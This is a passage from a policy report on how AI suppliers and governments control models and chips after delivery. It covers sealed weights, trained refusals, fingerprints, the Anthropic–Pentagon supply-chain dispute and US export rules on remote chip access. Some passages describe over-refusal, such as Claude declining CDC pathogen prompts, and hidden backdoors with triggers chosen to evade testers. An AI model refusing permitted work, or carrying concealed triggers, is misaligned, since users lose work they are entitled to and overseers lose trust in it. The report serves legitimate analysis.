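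| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, five requests a second | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Mostly under 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training two models of 41 and 43 billion weights | 10–13% |
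| Nvidia | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |

The tests are hard to compare because they differ in almost everything except the protection, but a customer with recent chips and well-configured software can probably expect to lose a few per cent of performance when running a single model. With a 3% loss, the customer would need about 103 servers to do the work of 100. A 17% loss would raise that to about 120, which is expensive but might be acceptable to a customer with no other way of getting the model. The two companies with the best results, Nvidia and Confidential.ai, have an interest in making the technology look practical.

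None of these tests shows that the protection keeps secrets. Asad and Grunseid exclude security from their study, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, one of the usual safeguards, switched off.

### Gemini on customers' premises

Google's commercial product shows how a supplier can divide these powers. Shirodkar (2025) announced in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that Gemini would run on Nvidia Blackwell systems in customers' own data centres. Nvidia said that its confidential computing would protect sensitive code in the Gemini models from unauthorised access. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that the air-gapped version was generally available by August 2025, while the connected version was still in preview.

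When ordering the connected version, the customer must give Google the server's identification details. Google Cloud lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is among Google's faster and cheaper models. Whatever the reason, a leak of this model would harm Google less than a leak of its most capable one.

The customer can use the model but cannot change its weights. Shirodkar suggests supplying a company's documents along with each question, which can make retraining unnecessary. This may suit a bank that wants answers about its internal rules, but a laboratory that wants to teach a model a new skill would probably need readable weights or a training service from Google.

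The air-gapped version gives Google less contact with the model but more control over the equipment. Google Cloud describes it as completely disconnected and running on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies, whereas customers buy their own certified servers for the connected version. Supplying the hardware lets Google choose and inspect the machine before delivery. After delivery, Google can stop the model only if the site needs a new permit, and Shirodkar does not say in the announcement whether it needs one.

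Shirodkar says that the air-gapped product has authorisation for US government missions classified Secret and Top Secret. This is evidence that the government trusts the product with sensitive data, but it is much weaker evidence that Google's weights would be safe from the government agency that has the machine.

Cirrascale, a company that resells the service, offers both versions. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, makes a stronger claim about security in a Network World article reposted on longform.social. He says the model stays in memory instead of on a hard drive, and the machine turns itself off if somebody intrudes, so "the model is gone". Shutting down would erase a readable copy in memory. But an air-gapped server must reload the model from somewhere after losing power, so there is presumably an encrypted copy on a drive or on another machine at the site. Driggers is selling the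 product, and his claim would be more convincing with an independent test of what counts as an intrusion and how reliably the machine detects one.

### What the chipmaker does not promise

The limits of Nvidia's security promises are particularly important for sealed weights. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the attacks that the company's confidential mode is designed to resist, including software attacks, a return to older software with known flaws, and "basic physical attacks", such as a device that listens to the connection between the main processor and the GPU. "Sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service (stopping the machine from working) are outside its scope.

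Excluding denial of service does the supplier little harm, because a customer that unplugs its own server only loses the model, and one that cuts the connection loses it when the permission expires. Excluding sophisticated physical attacks is much more serious, because the customer has the machine.

A cloud company has little reason to take its own servers apart to read its tenants' data, and it would lose business if it were caught. When encrypted weights are on a customer's hardware, the owner of the machine is the party most likely to want to read them.

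Under an industry definition cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, confidential computing should make such attacks no longer "economically or logically viable". The same protection might meet that standard for one company's sales records but not for a model worth far more to an attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical access among the hardware risks, and researchers with physical access have broken protections of this kind.

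The chip generation also affects what the protection covers. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, when eight Hopper GPUs work together in protected mode, they do not encrypt the traffic between them, but Blackwell GPUs do. The server that Google certifies for connected Gemini has eight H200s, which are Hopper chips. If Google divides a model among them in that mode, some of the data inside the server travels unencrypted. This gap would not by itself give the customer the model, because most of the traffic while a model is running consists of intermediate results, not weights.

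Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack of its next-generation Vera Rubin chips. The additional protected memory would let a supplier seal a model too big for eight GPUs. But the rack would still be in the customer's building, so the supplier would also need a stronger promise about physical attacks.

Guards, seals and inspections can make up for some of this, but not if a state seizes the machine and sends the inspectors away. Only the hardware then protects the weights, and Nvidia does not claim that its hardware can withstand a sophisticated attack.

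### Copying and misuse through ordinary answers

A customer can copy some of a model's abilities without decrypting anything, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but it may be good enough for the customer's purpose, and the supplier cannot withdraw it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a model's owner also needs defences against attempts to extract the weights and design from a deployed model, which encrypting the file does not provide.

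One server can produce a great deal of training material. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, eight protected B200s running MiniMax-M2.7 generated about 5,700 tokens a second. At that rate, a customer could collect nearly 15 billion tokens in 30 days. A supplier running the same model in its own cloud could look for suspicious patterns in the questions and close the account. If the server is on the customer's premises, the supplier may see only that it is switched on.

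The supplier could build a limit on the number of answers into the protected software, and the customer could not remove it without failing attestation. But an honest customer with thousands of employees might reach the limit as quickly as one trying to copy the model. A limit would also conflict with Dell's promise of unlimited use.

Sealing does even less to prevent harmful use by an authorised customer. A ministry could buy a model to translate documents and then use it to search private messages for critics of the government. The hardware would be genuine and the software unchanged, so the key service would renew the permission. If the system encrypts questions all the way to the protected virtual machine, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for customers who want privacy, the supplier could not see what the ministry was asking.

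The supplier can put a filter in the protected software to refuse certain requests. The filter has to judge each request mostly from its text, and a request to translate a message looks much the same whether it comes from a tourist or a secret policeman. The filter may also be hard to update. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 within three weeks because it controlled the servers. At an air-gapped site, somebody would have to carry the new filter into the building, and a customer misusing the model could refuse to install it and keep using the model until its permit ran out.

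## Limits and identifying marks trained into a delivered model

A developer can train a limit into the model weights instead of adding a separate filter. Every copy of the weights then includes the limit, even one on an air-gapped server or a thief's laptop.

Trained refusals are the most familiar example. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and that tendency becomes part of the weights. The federal appeals court ruling *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with its Claude models. The company has blocked them from specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains them on a written constitution, a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. A customer can test fairly easily for a ban on weapons design. Refusals based on general principles are harder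 to predict, because nobody can list in advance every request that might conflict with those principles.

A developer can also leave out knowledge of a dangerous subject by removing texts about it before training. The model then answers badly on that subject, however the user phrases the question. A fingerprint is a mark, such as an odd reply to a secret question, that lets the supplier recognise its own model later but does not restrict anything.

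The supplier makes all these choices before delivery. Unlike an offline licence or a sealed model's renewable key, a trained limit doesn't let the supplier respond to what it learns after delivery. If it discovers a new kind of misuse, it cannot add a refusal to copies that customers already hold. It also cannot relax a refusal in those copies if the refusal turns out to block a hospital's legitimate work. Trained limits restrict what a model does, but they don't let the supplier observe or end its use.

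### How long trained limits last

Limits trained into a model last as long as that version of the model does while the weights stay sealed, because the customer cannot retrain it. A customer who can read the weights can retrain the model at relatively low cost.

Trained refusals are usually the first limit to fail. Refusal training teaches the model when to withhold an answer but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the weights, and researchers have repeatedly found that modest retraining can undo it. Adding knowledge the model never had should be harder than removing refusals, because the holder has to teach it from scratch.

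For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Filtering outperformed limits added after training by more than a factor of ten and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

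How much protection this gives depends on what the holder can afford. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For 6.9 billion weights and 300 million tokens, C is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 achieving 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second would need under nine hours. The filtering therefore held up against an effort that a small company could make overnight on one chip, which is much better than refusals usually manage. A state could spend thousands of times more, and the experiment does not settle what would happen then. The models were also small. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models in the confidential computing tests, has 33 times as many weights.

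In the experiment, the filtered models could also use the missing information without retraining when somebody supplied it with the question or let the model search for it. A holder who already has the right documents can exploit this weakness by giving them to the model.

Filtering training data also works against only some kinds of misuse. A developer can remove specialised texts on pathogens and still have a model that writes good software. But mass surveillance relies on translating, summarising and matching names, and a model without those skills would be useless to almost everyone. A trained refusal might catch an openly worded request for surveillance, but, like a filter, it has difficulty distinguishing translation for surveillance from other translation. For uses like this, a supplier mostly has to rely on a contract.

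### What a fingerprint can prove

A supplier could fingerprint a model by training it to answer a few secret, meaningless questions with particular words. If the supplier later suspects that a company is selling access to a stolen copy, it can ask that company's service those questions. Suppose the service gives the expected answers to five out of five. If an unrelated model would match each answer by chance once in 1,000 tries, and the questions are independent, it would match all five once in 10¹⁵ tries. By giving each customer's copy different questions, the supplier could also find out whose copy had leaked.

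A match would be useful evidence for a claim that somebody had copied the model in breach of its licence, but the claim would also need evidence of who copied it and whether they had permission. Because people can forge records of a model's origin, as Ansari warns, a court would want to know that the supplier had chosen its questions before the dispute. An earlier deposit of the questions with a third party could show this.

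A copied model works just as well with a fingerprint as without one. If a company is using the copy, the supplier can ask a court to order it to stop, and the order may work if the company has offices and bank accounts in the court's jurisdiction. If a foreign ministry runs the copy on an air-gapped network, the supplier cannot send it the questions that test for the fingerprint. Retraining may weaken the fingerprint, so a model that fails the test may still be a copy.

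### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US military has produced an unusually detailed record of what a supplier can do to a model after delivery. Much of it comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

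American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms for this work were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

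In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

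On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide the models without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second implied that it was essential. Lin later counted this contradiction against the government.

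Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

### Which powers Anthropic had

The Department's first explanation relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could control Claude while it was in use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a 2 March memorandum that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

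Anthropic answered with a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. According to the parts that Lin cites, Anthropic hands the model over to the Department or one of its main contractors and has no access to it afterwards. It cannot alter the deployed model, shut it down or see what users type. The model does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Department and outside cloud companies would test before deployment.

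The declaration comes from an employee of the company it helps, so it needs some corroboration, and the government's conduct in court provides a good deal. The government submitted nothing to rebut Ramasamy on access, and it relied on his description of the testing in its own argument. Lin wrote that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

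The comparison with the commercial version of Claude shows how much control Anthropic gave up:

| Power | Commercial Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov on the Department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Yes | Yes, including the two disputed bans |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, to the extent that Anthropic trained them in before delivery |
| Updates | Anthropic can replace the model itself | Anthropic can offer a new model, and the Department decides whether to deploy it |
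| Sight of use | Yes, through automated safeguards that detect harmful activity | No |
| Remote shut-off | Yes, as the suspension of two models in June 2026 showed | No |

Monitoring inside a delivered model gives the supplier some control only if the supplier receives the results. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

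The two restrictions that caused the dispute were in the contract, but Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If an officer had used Claude Gov to search through Americans' messages, Anthropic would not have known, and nothing would have stopped the search unless the model refused. The company could have objected, sued or declined to supply the next version, but only if someone had told it about the search.

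The government had some reason to think that Anthropic wanted more than this. Michael said in a declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them "in real time" for permission to make an exception to either ban. Anthropic would then have had a say during an operation. Its power would still have been contractual, because the model would have worked as usual even if an officer had skipped the call. But a promise to call a supplier during a crisis does constrain a military that intends to honor its contracts.

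An Anthropic executive added to the distrust by questioning Claude's use in an overseas operation while speaking to a software company that supported it. Media reports that Anthropic put in the record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. The D.C. Circuit took the episode more seriously and said it had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

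The best-documented refusals happened at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts in 2025. The agency has good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens, a subject that calls for caution in a model built for the general public. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied. But the agency needed the supplier's help to get its answers. If the same limits had been in a static model on an isolated network, the agency would have had to wait for a replacement.

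### Two laws with different tests

Both of the laws Hegseth used let the Department exclude a supplier from certain information technology contracts. Both also require him to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Each law's definition of a supply chain risk begins with sabotage and malicious functions and ends with a more general phrase, and the outcome in court depended largely on the differences in wording:

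| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| General phrase for what they might do | "otherwise subvert" the system | "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| General phrase for the effect | "otherwise degrade" its function | "otherwise manipulate" its function |
| Ruling | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
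| Result | Anthropic won | The Department won, 2–1 |

Lin held that § 3252 was about covert acts and hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms in public. The government argued that Anthropic's hostility made sabotage more likely. Lin found nothing to support the inference that a company that disagreed openly would secretly poison a model, and she pointed to the government's own behaviour. On 4 March, two days after calling the company a hostile party in a memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here."

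She also ruled on broader grounds, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had told Congress that no less intrusive measures were available, but had not discussed any. The Department could have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

The other case went directly to the appeals court, as § 4713 requires. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, Anthropic accepted that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. It objected to the use of a law that it said Congress had designed to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors. The company argued that Hegseth had identified no genuine supply chain risk, skipped the required procedure and failed to consider narrower measures, including operational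 controls.

The hearing on 19 May suggested how the judges would split. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess the Secretary. The third judge, Karen Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

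### Katsas and Henderson on "manipulate"

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under § 3252, but held that § 4713 does not require a bad motive. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* has the fullest summary of his reasoning. The law uses "manipulate" twice, once for what a supplier does to a product and once for the effect on how the product works. Katsas concluded that the word does not always imply bad intent. In Katsas's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by deliberately training it to decline certain tasks, whatever its reasons.

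On this reading, a trained refusal is enough, even if the supplier never accesses or changes the model again. According to RedState, Katsas called Anthropic's manipulation of Claude a "certainty" rather than a risk, while accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions".

Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should be read more narrowly. The phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so in her view it should cover only similarly subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced, in good faith, lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

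Her reading better explains why Congress put "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the definition. If any deliberate shaping of a product counts as manipulation, those words add very little, because every saboteur also manipulates the product. Katsas has the stronger point about the contrast between the two laws. Congress wrote "an adversary" in one and "any person" in the other, and a court should hesitate to treat the phrases as equivalent.

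The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. Lin looked at much the same events and saw retaliation for criticism, but the D.C. Circuit held that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential. According to the National Law Review's summary, the court noted that the Department had tolerated years of the company's advocacy before then.

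The majority also accepted that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, because Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to the delay and expense of reviewing each military use of Claude. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority doubted that the label had done more harm than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

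### Whether built-in refusals and future updates are a risk

By the time of the ruling, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm analysis plainly sympathetic to Anthropic, the court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

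The government's concern about refusals is reasonable. When software declines a soldier's request at a critical moment, the effect on the soldier is much the same whether someone triggered the refusal just then or trained it into the model a year earlier. Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models stopping unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses.

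Anthropic's best answer is that the Department tests each model before using it. The testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. The Department can reject a model that refuses too often. A deployed model will not become more restrictive later, because its weights do not change.

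Testing can miss rare refusals, though. If a model answers all 10,000 prompts in a test, the tester can be about 95% confident that it refuses fewer than 0.03% of similar requests. At 100,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to 30 refusals a day. Most would probably be trivial, and a user could often rephrase the request, but prompts in an unusual operation are the least likely to resemble those in the test. A deliberately hidden fault would be even harder to find, because whoever hid it would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try.

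These difficulties apply to every model whose weights a customer cannot interpret, and the government conceded that this is true of Anthropic's technology. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model removes Anthropic's refusals, but the Department gets no better view of what the new supplier trained in. Hegseth pointed to other suppliers' willingness, telling Anthropic that they had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. A supplier's agreement to "all lawful uses" makes it less likely to train in unwelcome limits on purpose, but does not reduce the refusals that training produces by accident.

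The argument from updates is weaker. Anthropic could train a more restrictive Claude, but the Department controls when a new version goes into service and could keep the old one, though it would fall behind as other models improved. This gives Anthropic the same sort of influence that a chipmaker has over a customer who wants next year's chips, but it doesn't let Anthropic change a model in the middle of a battle. Lin noted that concerns about future models were therefore not urgent. She also thought that many defence software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so this risk was not unique to Anthropic.

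The evidence in both cases suggests that Anthropic had real influence over how Claude Gov behaved but no control over it while it was in use. The two bans it fought for depended almost entirely on the Department keeping its word. The Department could have signed the contract and broken it with little risk of discovery, yet it treated the terms as a serious obstacle, presumably because its lawyers and contractors would have to respect them. A contract can restrain an organisation that expects to follow it far more effectively than a refusal trained into the model can.

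### Consequences for other suppliers

Katsas's interpretation of § 4713 covers much more than trained refusals. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, and so might "deny" the government access. A developer that can send updates might "manipulate" its product. On the same reasoning, an AI chip that needed an offline licence would be an easier target than Claude, because its supplier could actually stop it from working. The law allows but does not require the government to exclude such products. The Pentagon will probably never act against most suppliers with these ordinary commercial features, but they now have more reason to be careful when they disagree with it.

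If the US military considers an American company's openly declared refusals a security risk, a foreign government has at least as much reason to worry about them, because it has less influence over the company's training decisions and may have no equivalent supplier at home. A model that it can retrain gives such a buyer an advantage that promises about updates or shut-offs do not.

The ruling may not last, because on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds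 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Unless the court changes the result, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Department, although Lin has struck down the parallel designation.

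## Legal duties that follow chips after export

The contract terms for Claude restrained the Pentagon although nothing in the delivered model enforced them, and export law can restrain the holder of a chip in much the same way. A holder that breaks the law still has a working chip, but it risks prosecution and may find that nobody will sell it the next one. (An export licence is a government's written permission, not a file that the chip checks.)

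The US Export Administration Regulations continue to apply to an advanced chip after its first sale. A company in Singapore that ships the chip to Thailand is making a "reexport", and one that passes it to another firm in Singapore is making an "in-country transfer". Either can require a licence from BIS, even if no American takes part. According to a legal summary in the National Law Review (2026), a controlled chip made outside the United States also stays under these rules after someone builds it into a foreign server.

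An export licence can set conditions that apply after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms for selling certain chips to China. Its conditions include a cap on sales to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. In late February, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, so the conditions had not yet been tested on that chip.

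BIS can also cut off a company's future supply by adding it to the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send American technology to a listed company needs a licence, which BIS often refuses.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

For several years, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but these rules apparently let them rent time on those chips in other countries. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, but did not say whether this covered renting out a chip's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

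The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the gap with a 132-page rule on remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The announcement also says, oddly, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing the rule.

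The rule came into force on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final rule", meaning BIS put it into effect before taking comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice.

### The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP

Section 744.24, the central provision, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip if the sender knows that the chip is going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable. A covered company is one whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and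 Iran.

TPP, or total processing performance, measures a chip's speed. To calculate it, one takes the number of multiplications and additions the chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

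At $30,000 each, these chips would cost about $23 million. The National Law Review gives the equivalent numbers for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

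The threshold is low compared with that of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the next administration never enforced. That rule allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP per year without a licence.

Because TPP measures speed, a company that rents 700 H100s for a day counts the same as one that rents them for a year. A tenant running 757 H100s, just under the limit, at 40% of their rated speed could do a little under 10²⁵ operations in a year, about half the estimated number used to train GPT-4.

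Access at linked data centres counts together towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies at one site and 300 at a linked site, the total of 800 exceeds the threshold.

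But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator exceeding the threshold. If the company trained one model across all ten sites, BIS might treat the sites as linked because they would be sharing work. Running a separate copy of a finished model at each site doesn't require the sites to share work, so the threshold probably limits large training runs more than it limits inference.

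BIS also applies a second test, based on its current reading of the 2023 rule. This test covers exports to a data centre where a covered company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. The tests catch different arrangements:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Over 12,000,000 TPP? | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No (9.5 million) | Yes |
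| 1,000 | 800 | Yes (12.7 million) | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | No (11.1 million) | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes (15.8 million) | No |

Section 744.24 does not cover chips in American data centres, because they have not been exported, so a Chinese company can rent them without triggering the rule. The section also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, if somebody files a report with BIS.

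### When installed chips need permission

Section 744.24 can start to apply to a chip years after delivery, even if the chip never moves. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese companies, and the seller has no reason to expect any other use. Section 744.24 requires no licence for this sale. A year later, the operator rents 700 of the chips to a Chinese company. Those chips total 11.1 million TPP, and the rental still needs no licence. If the operator then rents another 100 to a second Chinese company, the total for covered companies reaches 12.7 million TPP, and the operator needs authorisation from BIS.

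BIS does this by treating the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale explains that the duty falls on whoever has or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that played no part in importing it. At the time of the sale, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of this kind would require a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says this duty applies even when the shipment itself needs no licence.

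Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that do not obtain one "face future export restrictions", according to the passage Morrison Foerster quotes. They would lose future supply, but BIS has no way to switch off the chips they already have, and they could go on renting them out.

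An operator has a firm deadline, but its legal duty is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not clearly identify which prohibition these licences would lift, or define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold.

### What a supplier must find out

To apply section 744.24, a chip supplier needs information that normally only the data centre has:

- how much computing power each customer rents, in TPP;
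- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters;
- whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies;
- whether any customer resells its capacity, or uses it to train or supply models for a covered company;
- whether the data centre shares work with other sites, and who rents capacity there.

BIS expects the supplier to collect the data centre's checks on its own customers and to be able to produce them. A data centre may regard its customer list as a trade secret, but if it can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

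Attestation and Fleet Intelligence leave most of these questions unanswered because neither identifies the company paying for the computing time or that company's owners.

### The five countries

The rule also adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The requirement applies to these chips regardless of their purpose or number. A Malaysian bank that buys ten H100s would generally need a licence, even though that is only about 1% of the threshold in section 744.24.

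BIS will decide each application individually, considering American security and foreign policy, the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The reports must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

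The exemption does not cover section 744.24. An American cloud company can receive chips at its Malaysian data centre without the country licence, but it would need authorisation to rent 800 of the H100s there to Chinese customers.

### Proven smuggling and allegations

The remote-access rule is too new to have an enforcement record, so the best evidence comes from earlier controls on shipments. Some smuggling certainly occurred despite those controls. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reports that Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports.

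Other cases rest on charges that the defendants may contest. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported that the authorities had detained two more men in the same operation, accusing them of belonging to a "sophisticated smuggling network", and had seized over $50 million worth of GPUs. The Justice Department's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology* describes a Florida case in which prosecutors allege that four people took part in a scheme from September 2023 to November 2025. The March 2026 indictment in the Super Micro case, which involves an American server maker, likewise contains allegations that prosecutors have yet to prove in court.

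The US government can be slow to act even when it has a suspect. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that American authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2024 over possible export violations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's decision.

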